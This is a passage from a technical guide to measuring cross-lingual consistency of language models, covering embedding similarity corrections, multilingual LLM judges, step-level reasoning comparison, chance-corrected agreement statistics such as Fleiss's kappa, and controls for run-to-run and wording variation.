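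Native speakers also rated how well the translations preserved the information, giving averages from 4.10 out of 5 for Persian to 4.59 for French. Nobody rated how well they preserved empathy, because the researchers couldn't easily find multilingual raters with clinical training. The empathy scores are therefore less certain, since a translation can keep every fact but change the tone. For example, English has only one word for the formal and informal German "you". A translator can also turn clumsy text into fluent English, hiding problems that a reader of the original would notice.

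Checking the claims usually costs more than translating. If each answer contains 20 claims and the evaluator checks them one at a time, a pair of answers needs 40 calls to check the claims and two to extract them. For 150 questions in 30 languages, that is 189,000 calls per model. Gupta and colleagues used an open model as the evaluator to keep the cost down. The method also needs a translator for every language, and NLLB covers 204 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

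### Comparing sentence embeddings

A multilingual encoder is a model that turns text into a vector, called an embedding, and tries to give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. Testers usually compare two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and those at right angles score 0.

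Comparing answers with a multilingual sentence encoder is fast and takes little compute, but the raw scores are hard to interpret. Xing and colleagues used the encoder LaBSE to compare short factual answers in 12 languages. The correct answers scored only 0.849 when compared with each other, so GPT-3.5's score of 0.706 is better than it looks.

The scores for unrelated sentences also vary by language pair, because an encoder may align some languages more closely than others. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) measured this with LaBSE for 21 language pairs in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*. On one set of questions, the average cosine similarity for unrelated sentences ranged from 0.157 to 0.381.

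They corrected for this by estimating two values for each language pair. The floor is the average cosine between sentences from answers to different questions. For the ceiling, a language model translates sentences from the answers into the other language, and the researchers take the 90th percentile of the cosines between the sentences and their translations. The corrected score is

(raw cosine − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

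Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. The invented example below shows how the same raw cosine can lead to different scores.

| | First language pair | Second language pair |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Ceiling | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Raw cosine | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Corrected score | 0.44/0.80 = 0.55 | 0.22/0.55 = 0.40 |

The correction aligns only the two ends of the scale, so a score of 0.5 may still mean different things for different language pairs. Most good translations also score below 1, because the ceiling is the 90th percentile. A tester needs to estimate the floor and ceiling again for every encoder. With another encoder, BGE-M3, the floors on the same questions ranged only from 0.008 to 0.022.

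No correction can restore meaning that the encoder's vectors don't capture. As the example of the flights between New York and Florida showed, an encoder can give almost identical vectors to two sentences with different meanings. The risk is greater when a single vector represents a long answer, because one wrong number or missing "not" may hardly change the vector.

### Using a model as judge

A tester can show a judge both answers and ask whether they mean the same thing, or have the judge score each answer separately and then compare the scores. Separate scoring can miss differences in content, because two answers can both get four out of five for different reasons. It also requires a judge that applies the same standard in every language.

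Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this requirement with five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They gave each model the same correct answers in several languages (25 languages in total across five tasks) and asked for either a correct/incorrect verdict or a grade from 1 to 5. They measured agreement across languages with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their summary gives an average of about 0.3, but the values in their main table average 0.24 for verdicts and 0.17 for grades.

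Part of the reason is that they tested only correct answers, and kappa can be very low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. On a reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14, so its verdicts in any two languages must have matched about 96% of the time. Llama 3.3 had a kappa of 0.07 on the same test, but its verdicts matched only about 69% of the time, which is a serious inconsistency.

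Fu and Liu also tried several ways to make judges more consistent:

- Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades helped, raising kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on the reading test.
- A more detailed marking guide lowered the result with explanations from 0.32 to 0.22.
- Larger models weren't reliably more consistent than smaller ones.
- A majority vote of three open models was more consistent than the worst of the three in eight of ten comparisons, but it beat the best in only two.

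Fu and Lu's later paper, *When Languages Disagree* (2026), added wrong answers, giving judges a mix of about half right and half wrong. Their method has the judge translate each item and mark the versions separately. If the verdicts differ too much, the judge sees all of them with its reasons and tries again, up to three times. The method raised both accuracy and kappa for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the two tests reported for them.

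The kappa values are doubtful. GPT-4.1 started with an accuracy of 94.6% and a kappa of 0.29 on one test. If that accuracy is an average over languages and the right verdict is the same in each, pairs of languages should agree on at least 89% of items on average. If half the answers being judged were wrong, kappa would be at least 0.78.

Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, found much higher consistency with newer models. They took multiple-choice questions in 23 languages and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. The judges saw all four options and decided whether the proposed answer was correct. One judge, Jev, produces only probabilities for the possible verdicts.

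| Judge | Accuracy | Same verdict as in English | Kappa, all languages | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 96.1% | 97.8% | 0.95 | $0.82 |
| Jev | 89.6% | 93.4% | 0.81 | $0.03 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.9% | 85.7% | 0.63 | $0.16 |

Here too, averages hide poor results in some languages. Jev gave the same verdict in Yoruba as in English only 77.5% of the time. Across languages with few resources, 10.5% of its verdicts were right in English but wrong in the other language, while the reverse was true of 1.4%. In most of the new errors, Jev accepted a wrong answer. If a tester used such a judge to decide whether answers are correct, a model could look more consistent across languages than it is.

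The judges were much less reliable at rating quality. On responses in 47 language varieties, all three judges' ratings correlated only weakly with human ratings, at about 0.3. A judge can therefore be highly consistent on factual questions and still be poor at determining whether two long answers are equally good.

The judge's prompt also affects the grades, and the effect differs between judges. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, compared nine ways of prompting four open models as judges in 27 languages. Writing the instructions in the language of the answer instead of English raised Gemma 3's average grade by 0.83 points out of 5 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Gemma's rise may be due more to the unusually low grades it gave under its usual prompt than to the change of language. Even so, a tester who changes both the judge and the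 prompt between two studies can't meaningfully compare the results.

Machine-translating answers before a judge compares them can also bias the result. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that judges tend to prefer machine-translated text, especially in low-resource languages. A judge comparing an original English answer with a translated one may therefore favour the translation because of its style.

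### When the answers match but the reasoning differs

Sun and colleagues tested whether models give similar explanations in different languages when their final answers agree. They used six models: GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. Each model answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. MMLU-ProX has multiple-choice academic questions, SciBench has science calculations, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require everyday knowledge.

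The models had to write their reasoning in numbered steps. The researchers compared two answers only if both were correct, and they dropped a question if a model judge rejected the reasoning behind any of its correct answers. They then computed three scores:

- Whole-answer similarity is the cosine between two vectors, each representing a complete answer.
- Step-level similarity matches every step with the most similar step in the other answer, using corrected cosines between sentences. The researchers average the best matches in each direction and take the harmonic mean of the two averages.
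- Order consistency measures whether matching steps come in the same order, from −1 for reversed to 1 for identical.

Suppose the three steps of one answer have best matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the two steps of the other have best matches of 0.9 and 0.7. The averages are 0.7 and 0.8, so the step-level score is about 0.75. Merging or splitting steps lowers the score, but the effect is limited because several steps can match the same one.

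The table gives the average over the six models.

| Benchmark | Whole answer | Steps | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| SciBench | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| StrategyQA | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Across all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, whole-answer similarity ranged from 0.770 to 0.857 and step-level similarity from 0.502 to 0.629. For example, an English answer and a Spanish answer both said that sandals are unsafe in snow. The English answer covered the properties of sandals, the conditions in snow, the risks, and whether thick socks would help. The Spanish answer started with the risks and then compared sandals with winter boots. Their whole-answer similarity was 0.875, but their step-level similarity was only 0.338.

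The difference between the two scores can't be interpreted directly, because they come from different encoders and only the step-level score uses the correction. Sun and colleagues therefore compared rankings. Of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-answer similarity, 52.1% to 67.3% were outside the top quarter for step-level similarity. That share would be about 75% if the two scores were unrelated, so the whole-answer score gives some information about the steps, but not much. The result was similar when both scores came from the same encoder.

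A test with one English explanation and altered Chinese versions shows what each score detects.

| Chinese version | Whole answer | Steps | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 0.851 | 0.827 | 0.960 |
| Same steps in reverse order | 0.834 | 0.857 | −0.964 |
| Specific dates replaced by general claims | 0.779 | 0.366 | 0.643 |
| Unrelated reasoning | 0.346 | 0.035 | 0.495 |

Whole-answer similarity barely changed when the steps were in reverse order. The direct translation scored only 0.827 for its steps, so the main results of 0.502 to 0.629 are closer to the practical maximum than they appear.

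Bilingual volunteers then rated whether the reasoning in pairs of explanations by Claude Opus 4.6 was the same, partly different or substantially different. They rated 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs without seeing any scores. Their ratings correlated with step-level similarity at 0.37 and 0.44, but with whole-answer similarity at −0.07 and 0.03. The difference between the correlations for the two measures was statistically significant in both studies.

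The researchers also gave GPT-5.6 the same instructions for the English–Chinese pairs. In the first round, its ratings had a correlation of 0.24 with the human ratings, compared with 0.42 for step-level similarity. The sample is too small to show that step-level similarity is better than GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 never chose "substantially different", even for pairs on which all the human raters did.

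Wrong reasoning can still get a high step-level score. In all seven languages, Claude Opus 4.6 denied that Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office is a European political agency, which is wrong according to the answer key. Its explanations had an average step-level similarity of 0.756, well above the usual level for correct answers.

Low scores can still help a reviewer decide which pairs to read. Among 11,401 English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs with matching answers, 225 shared a wrong answer. The quarter of pairs with the lowest step-level scores contained 44% of these errors, compared with 29% for the whole-answer score and 25% for a random selection. Most of this advantage probably comes from hard questions, which produce both more errors and more varied reasoning.

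Sun and colleagues set several limits on their findings:

- They studied the explanations that users see, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.
- The scores depend on the encoder. With a smaller one, the average gap between whole-answer and step-level similarity for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.207 to 0.125, so they trust rankings more than absolute values.
- The human studies were small, covered one model, and included English in every pair. The raters agreed with each other only moderately.
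- A low score shows that two explanations differ, which may be harmless. The study doesn't show that the differences mislead anyone.
- Some of the variation also appears between English answers to paraphrased questions, although the explanations differed more across languages.

### Rubrics for tone and completeness

None of these scores measures whether a reply is suitably polite or gives users everything they need. A tester can check both with a rubric, a fixed list of criteria that people apply to every answer. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* proposes a rubric for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that covers formality, completeness and cultural fit.

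The criteria are useful, but the study is too weak to support conclusions about Claude. It used only 12 prompts, its author was the only rater, and it reports no rubric scores. It also describes one of its main examples inconsistently. In the results section, the Spanish replies to an ambiguous question give advice without asking what the user meant, but in the discussion they ask for clarification.

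Its examples can still help a tester turn broad criteria into questions that different raters should answer the same way. For instance, when asked for emotional support, Claude gave a national helpline number only in German. In Romanian, its advice on honouring a dead relative mentioned no Romanian Orthodox customs.

| Criterion | Possible question for raters |
|---|---|
| Formality | Does the reply address the user as formally as the situation requires? |
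| Completeness | Does the reply name a helpline that the user can call? |
| Cultural fit | Does the reply mention at least one relevant local custom? |

At least two fluent speakers should rate each reply in its original language, because translation can change the tone. The tester should write the rating questions before reading the replies, and publish the ratings and how often the raters agreed. Word count is a poor measure of completeness. Claude's French replies had 30% more words than its German ones, but German often uses one word where French uses several.

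### Choosing a method

When the answers are short facts, it is usually best to match them to a fixed list. The tester can collect each answer's accepted names in every language, for example from Wikidata, and give those names the same code. A strong judge can handle answers that match no name on the list. Embedding similarity is a poor choice here, since even correct answers can score well below 1.

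To compare long factual answers, the tester needs to check the claims in each answer against the other, normally after translation. Reporting precision and recall separately helps, because low recall points to missing information and low precision points to added or contradictory claims. The tester should also publish the score for English text translated into each language and back. If tone matters, the tester also needs a rubric for it.

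When answers include reasoning, the tester should compare the final answers first and then the steps, checking the content of the steps separately from their order. Whole-answer similarity can identify answers on unrelated topics, but it is too coarse to show that two explanations agree. People should read a sample of the pairs with low step-level scores to find out whether the differences matter.

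With any of these methods, bilingual readers should check a random sample from every language, including pairs that the method counted as consistent. If the method makes many more mistakes in Yoruba than in Spanish, some of the difference between the two languages' scores may come from the method rather than the model.

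## Separating consistency from accuracy and chance

A model that answers every multiple-choice question correctly in both English and Spanish has a raw agreement of 100%. The model from earlier that always answers "A" also scores 100%, as long as the options are in the same order in both languages. To find out whether a model's score reflects more than accuracy or a bias toward one option, a tester has to estimate how often its answers would have matched for those reasons alone.

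### The agreement that accuracy produces

Suppose a model is right on a share a of the questions in one language and a share b in another, and each question has k options. Assume also that its errors in the two languages are independent, and that its wrong answers spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong options. Two answers can then match in two ways:

- Both are right, which has probability ab.
- Both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and they happen to be the same wrong option, which has probability 1/(k − 1).

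Adding these gives

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

The corrected score is the share of the possible excess that the model achieves:

corrected score = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. The table shows how an observed agreement of 85% translates into this score when there are four options.

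| Accuracy in both languages | Both right | Same wrong option | Expected agreement | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.0% | 0.3% | 81.3% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% | 0.78 |

The formula comes from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), which used it to compare different models. The formula assumes wrong answers are spread evenly across the incorrect options, because option C in one question is unrelated to option C in the next. How often each letter is chosen overall is therefore little help in predicting which wrong answer is tempting.

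An older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they differ. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used it to compare image classifiers with people, and notes that a score corrected for accuracy still isn't independent of it. For example, if accuracy is 90% in both languages, the answers can differ on at most 20% of the questions. Each percentage point of agreement then changes the corrected score by about 0.054, compared with 0.015 at 50% accuracy, so small errors in the data affect it much more. If both accuracies are 100%, the corrected score is 0/0, which is undefined.

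Unequal accuracies also limit how high the score can be, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains for the older measure. If a model is 90% accurate in one language and 60% in the other, at least 30% of its answers must differ, so the corrected score used here cannot exceed 0.33. A tester should always report the score with the two accuracies.

### Questions that are hard in every language

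A model's errors in two languages are rarely independent. In the Iranian entrance exams described earlier, GPT-5 got 84 of the 433 questions wrong in English and 90 wrong in Persian. If these errors were independent, about 17 questions would be wrong in both languages, but 56 were. GPT-5 chose the same wrong option in about 46 of those 56 cases, compared with about 19 if its wrong answers were spread evenly across the wrong options. Under both assumptions, the expected agreement is 65.2%. The observed agreement was 83.4%, which gives a corrected score of 0.52.

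Much of this is probably because some questions are hard in any language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) sorted the errors a large Qwen model made on competition maths problems in 11 languages. Most came from faulty logic or calculation rather than misunderstanding the question, and a problem requires the same calculation in every language.

Shared difficulty alone can produce a positive score. For example, a model might always answer the easy 80% of a test's questions correctly, but get each of the other 20% right only half the time in each language, independently, with its errors spread evenly across the wrong answers. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so the formula predicts 81.3% agreement. The actual agreement would be 86.7%, giving a corrected score of 0.29, even though the model's results on the hard questions are independent across languages.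 A positive score therefore shows that errors tend to occur on the same questions in both languages, but it doesn't show why.

### Fleiss's kappa

Fleiss's kappa estimates chance agreement without an answer key. Joseph Fleiss published it in 1971 to measure agreement among several human raters, and a consistency test puts languages in the place of the raters. Let N be the number of questions, n the number of languages, and nᵢⱼ the number of languages that give answer j to question i. Then

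Pₒ = Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (N × n × (n − 1))

Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ², where pⱼ is the share of all answers that are j

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the average pairwise agreement, which was 40% in the earlier invented example with five questions and four languages. The 20 answers were A seven times, B six times, C four times and D three times. Pₑ is therefore (49 + 36 + 16 + 9)/400, or 27.5%, and kappa is only 0.17.

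When every answer is the same, as with the model that always answers "A", Pₒ and Pₑ are both 1 and kappa is undefined. A real model can come close to this. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Grok and Qwen each gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of the Swiss votes. But Grok voted yes on only 6% to 17% of the proposals, depending on the language, while Qwen voted yes on about half. If each model's answers were independent across languages, these rates would produce the same answer in all four languages on about 61% of the votes for Grok and 12% for Qwen. Correcting for this chance agreement gives 0.57 for Grok and 0.81 for Qwen. The correction may understate Grok's consistency, because it treats agreement due to a preference for "no" as chance even if the model had good reasons to oppose most proposals.

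Researchers can also compute kappa from right/wrong marks instead of answers. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) does this for competition maths problems in up to 55 languages. This version of kappa shows whether a model solves the same problems in each language, but it counts two different wrong answers as a match. In one experiment, a small Qwen model generated several ways to continue each solution, and a second model selected the best. Accuracy over 14 languages rose with more computation, but kappa showed no clear trend.

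The choice of correction matters a great deal, as the four invented models in the table show. The table assumes that each question has four options, in the same order in every language, and that each letter is correct equally often.

| Model | Raw agreement | Corrected for accuracy | Kappa over answers | Kappa over right/wrong marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | Undefined | 1 | Undefined |
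| Always "A" | 100% | 1 | Undefined | 1 |
| 90% right, independent errors | 81.3% | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kappa over answers corrects for a preference for one option but not for accuracy, which is why the third model scores 0.75. The correction for accuracy does not account for a preference for one option. The model that always answers "A" is right 25% of the time, so its expected agreement is 25%, and it gets a perfect score because its answers always agree. Shuffling the options separately in each language removes this problem, as it does for raw agreement.

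### Counting invalid answers as disagreements

Models sometimes refuse to answer, or give a response that matches none of the options. The Swiss study dropped such responses, so a vote could count as consistent even if the model refused to answer in Romansh. Dropping them can make a model look more consistent than it is, especially if it tends to give such responses to the questions where its answers vary most.

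*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, by Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, introduces a variant called Singleton Fleiss's kappa. It puts each invalid response in its own category, so the response can't match any other. If the Japanese answer to the last question in the five-question example had been unreadable, the variant would give 0.18. Dropping the whole question would give 0.30, because the model's answers to that question all differed.

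The extra categories hardly affect chance agreement, since each adds only 1/(Nn)² to Pₑ. Resck and colleagues prove that, as the number of questions grows, the variant approaches a kappa in which invalid responses count as disagreements and add nothing to chance agreement. They also set the score to 0 when every answer is the same. However, the variant penalises a model for invalid responses even when they aren't the model's fault. For example, the answer-reading script in the maths test examined by Peter and colleagues mishandled some number formats, and these would count against the model here too.

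They applied the measure to 391 multiple-choice items in English, Spanish, Chinese, Indonesian, Persian, Korean, Arabic and Greek. The items were built from 79 questions about everyday life, such as "What is the most popular sport?", with country names removed. The last column gives the average when the prompt also stated the user's nationality.

| Model | All eight languages | English, Spanish and Chinese | Other five languages | All eight, nationality stated |
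|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.309 | 0.461 | 0.271 | 0.324 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.409 | 0.469 | 0.392 | 0.424 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.581 | 0.625 | 0.565 | 0.618 |

A low score in the first column isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who asks about sport in Korean may well want an answer about Korea. The last column is better evidence of a problem. A user's nationality doesn't change with the language of the prompt, yet stating it raised the scores by less than 0.04. A model could also be consistent without taking the nationality into account, for example by giving a Mexican user the American answer in all eight languages.

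All three models were less consistent in the five languages with less text on the web. Resck and colleagues treat this only as an association, because these languages also differ in script, family and translation quality. An automatic check of 240 samples found minor problems in 7% of the translated options.

Correcting for chance also reverses a ranking in the study. Llama's raw agreement was 62.6% when the prompt included worked examples and 61.5% after training for consistency, but its kappa was 0.436 with the examples and 0.484 after the training. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 34% with the examples and 25% after the training. Resck and colleagues explain that the examples led the model to repeat one option.

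### A measure based on probabilities

Goel and colleagues also developed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, a version of the accuracy correction that uses the probability of every option instead of only the chosen answer. For each question, it multiplies the two probabilities of each option and adds up the products. This sum is the chance that two answers would match if the model picked each at random according to its probabilities. Expected agreement uses the formula above, but a and b are now the average probabilities of the correct option.

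Using the probabilities reduces the effect of near ties. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 in one language and 0.51 and 0.49 in the other, its top answers differ, but the observed agreement is 0.50. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 in one language and 0.51 and 0.49 in the other, the top answers match, but the observed agreement is only slightly higher, at 0.51.

A disadvantage is that an uncertain model can get a low score even if its output probabilities are identical in both languages. Suppose it always gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong options 0.1. The observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so the score is 0.

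*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare languages. The study tested eight Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on 13,844 general-knowledge questions from 47 subjects in each of 20 languages. Larger models were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79 between size and average score. The correlation between accuracy and average score was also 0.79, compared with 0.97 between accuracy and Cohen's kappa, a similar statistic for two raters that doesn't correct for accuracy. The correction therefore seems to remove only part of the link. Eight models from two families are too few to separate the effects of size, accuracy and confidence.

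The researchers also compared each model's agreement with itself across languages to its agreement with other models in the same language. Qwen in Hindi, for example, tended to be more similar to Qwen in English than to Gemma in Hindi. This held for all eight models, even when they compared each one only with the model closest in size from the other family. With Cohen's kappa, however, the difference for the smallest Qwen model was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

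This comparison partly controls for shared difficulty. Hard questions should also make different models fail together, so if a model agrees with itself across languages more than different models agree with each other, that suggests something particular to the model. This could be knowledge it uses in several languages, but it could also be a preference for certain option letters, which the measure doesn't remove.

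Scores were higher in science and maths than in the humanities and social sciences. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the influence of culture on subjects such as ethics. Another possible reason is that numbers and formulas look much the same in every translation.

One worked example in the paper gives a score of 0.45 for two sets of six predictions, but it leaves out the term for matching wrong answers. An implementation that includes this term will give 0.43.

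### Testing whether a gain is only a gain in accuracy

A different approach is useful when a tester wants to know whether a new method makes a model more consistent or only more accurate. Diskind and colleagues developed a test that compares the method with a baseline:

1. Take every pair of answers to the same question in two languages, and sort the pairs into three groups: both right, one right, and both wrong.
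2. Measure how often the baseline's answers agree in each group.
3. Apply these rates to the new method's mix of groups. This gives the agreement to expect if the method changed only accuracy.
4. Compare the result with the new method's observed agreement.

Here is an invented example.

| Group | Baseline's agreement rate | Share of baseline's pairs | Share of new method's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
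| Both right | 100% | 40% | 65% |
| One right | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Agreement | | 49% observed | 69.5% expected |

If the new method's answers actually agree 74% of the time, the change in accuracy could explain 20.5 percentage points of the gain in agreement, but not the other 4.5.

Diskind and colleagues used questions about facts from Wikidata in 13 languages. In the baseline, the model answered directly in the language of the question. In one new method, it chose a language to work in, then translated its answer back. In another, it worked through the question in many languages and combined the answers. They also had the model reason in the question's own language, to see whether extra reasoning alone was enough.

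| Baseline | New method | Baseline agreement | Observed | Expected | Beyond expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Many languages | 49.8% | 74.1% | 68.1% | 6.0 points |
| Direct answer | Chosen language | 49.8% | 70.8% | 66.4% | 4.3 points |
| Direct answer | Reasoning in the question's language | 49.8% | 58.5% | 56.8% | 1.7 points |
| Reasoning in the question's language | Many languages | 58.5% | 74.1% | 69.6% | 4.5 points |
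| Reasoning in the question's language | Chosen language | 58.5% | 70.8% | 67.8% | 2.9 points |

Compared with direct answers, the two methods that change language raised agreement by 4 to 6 points more than expected. Most of the total increase accompanied higher accuracy. For example, working in many languages raised agreement by 24.3 points, and the change in the mix of groups accounts for 18.3 of those points.

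Two statistical tests support the result. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test compares the two methods within each of the three groups, then combines the comparisons into one test. The logistic regression models the odds that a pair agrees:

log odds of agreement = β₀ + β₁ × (one right) + β₂ × (both right) + β₃ × (new method)

Each term in brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't, so β₃ measures the effect of the method within a group. β₃ was 0.89 for many languages compared with direct answers, which multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.4. For a chosen language, β₃ was 0.66, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. Both tests gave p-values below 0.001 in all five comparisons.

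The p-values are probably too small, because both tests treat the language pairs as independent. A question asked in 13 languages yields 78 pairs, and each answer appears in 12 of them. Resampling whole questions, as Resck and colleagues did to estimate their margins of error, would avoid this problem.

The new method can also change which questions are in a group. If it corrects the easier errors, the questions still answered wrong may be ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. Agreement among wrong answers would then rise even if the method had no other effect on consistency.

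Errors by the model judges could also affect the results. One judge decided whether each answer was right, and a model also decided whether answers in different languages agreed. The researchers checked 100 examples by hand and found no errors in the judge's classification of answers as right or wrong, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Because of the risk of judge errors, *Where's Waldo?* (2026) compares each answer with a reference in the same language rather than directly with answers in other languages.

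### What agreement on wrong answers may mean

When a question has only one right answer, two right answers must agree, and a right answer can't agree with a wrong one. If the judging is accurate, any gain in agreement beyond what was expected in Diskind and colleagues' test must come from pairs in which both answers are wrong. In the invented example, the agreement rate among those pairs would have to rise from 30% to 60%. The model would be more predictable, but a user who got a wrong answer and asked again in another language would be more likely to get the same wrong answer.

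*Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (2024) finds that when models get a medical exam question wrong in both languages, they choose the same wrong answer more often than different ones. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options in a five-option question, the two wrong answers would match only a quarter of the time. The paper suggests comparing answers across languages to find those in which a model has low confidence, but this would miss every error that the model repeats in both languages.

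Han and colleagues interpret similar answers, even incorrect ones, as a sign that a model represents languages in a shared way. This is possible, but matching errors have other explanations:

- One wrong option may be tempting in any language. Goel and colleagues found that different models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so a shared error need not reveal anything particular to one model.
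- The model may prefer a certain letter or position.
- The answer key may be wrong, so that the model is right in both languages and the tester marks it wrong twice.
- All the translations may repeat an ambiguity or error in the original question.

Counting how often other models choose the same wrong option helps test the first explanation. A tester can check the second by shuffling the options and the last two by reading a sample of the matching errors. To make these checks possible, the tester should publish five counts for each pair of languages, shown here for GPT-5 in English and Persian: questions the model got right in both languages (315), right only in the first (34), right only in the second (28), wrong in both with the same answer (about 46), and wrong in both with different answers (about 10).

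## Running controls: is it the language or the wording?

Suppose a model gives different answers in English and Spanish to 23% of a set of questions. Some of those answers might also have differed if the tester had asked the same question twice in English or reworded it in English. Some of the Spanish questions may also contain translation errors. The tester needs a separate control for each of these possible causes.

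| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Random variation in generation | Run an identical prompt several times |
| Wording | Compare paraphrases within one language |
| Translation error | Repeat the comparison with checked translations |
| Language | Use several wordings in each language, and see what remains after subtracting the other causes |

### Splitting a disagreement rate

The invented figures below show how often two answers to the same question differ.

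| Comparison | English | Spanish | Average or combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, run twice | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| Two wordings in one language | 9% | 15% | 12% |
| English and Spanish, checked translations | | | 19% |
| English and Spanish, original translations | | | 23% |

Subtracting each row from the next splits the 23% into four parts:

- random variation: 6 points
- wording: 12 − 6 = 6 points
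- language: 19 − 12 = 7 points
- translation errors: 23 − 19 = 4 points

The controls need to cover both languages. If the tester had run them only in English, the part attributed to language would have been 19 − 9 = 10 points instead of 7. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) finds that answers vary significantly more from run to run in languages with less training data, so English-only controls will often exaggerate the effect of language.

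The reason for averaging is an identity. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives answer i in English, and qᵢ the probability that it gives the same answer in Spanish. Then

1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ = ½(1 − Σ pᵢ²) + ½(1 − Σ qᵢ²) + ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The left side is the chance that an English answer and a Spanish answer differ. The first two terms on the right are the average chance that two answers in the same language differ, and the last term is the part due to language.

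Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia 90% of the time in English and 70% of the time in Spanish, and otherwise says Sydney. Two English answers differ 18% of the time and two Spanish answers 42% of the time, which averages 30%. An English and a Spanish answer differ 34% of the time, so only 4 points are due to language. But the model is much less predictable in Spanish, and the calculation counts that as random variation. The tester should therefore report the English and Spanish columns separately, as well as the split between language and random variation.

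The split relies on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent and use the same settings.
- The wordings vary about as much in one language as in the other, and the tester compares every English wording with every Spanish one.
- The paraphrases keep the meaning.
- Correcting a translation removes the error without making the question easier in some other way.
- Two answers either match or they don't. With a graded score such as pairwise BLEU, the tester can still subtract, but the language part may come out below zero.

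With five wordings, three runs and two languages, each question needs 30 outputs, or 15,000 for a test of 500 questions. The result may also apply to only one model. *DEPART* (2026) uses a statistical model to attribute 7% to 9% of the variance in multilingual benchmark scores to particular models being unusually good or bad in particular languages.

### Repeated runs

In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran each prompt ten times on five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of their tests, ECLeKTic, takes questions from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, with the questions then translated into eleven others.

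Piratla and colleagues argue that averaging over many runs separates two kinds of error. Averaging makes the difference between languages clearer if the model's central answer is different in the second language, but brings the answers together if they only scatter more widely around the same central answer. The answers moved steadily closer as the number of runs rose from one to ten. The researchers estimate that about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, and 95% of the questions in a multiple-choice test, fit the scatter explanation.

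The 90% may be too high. It is the share of questions for which the averaged embeddings in the two languages were about as close as those of correct answers, and an answer with a wrong name or date can have an embedding close to that of a correct one. Still, the result shows that a single run per language can make a model's knowledge look more divided by language than it is.

Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero can change the answer as well as reduce the variation. When Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was established, it answered 1986 every time at temperature zero. At the default temperature, its answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. The correct answer is 1992. Hardware effects can also make outputs differ at temperature zero, and GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature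 at all, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out.

### Checked translations

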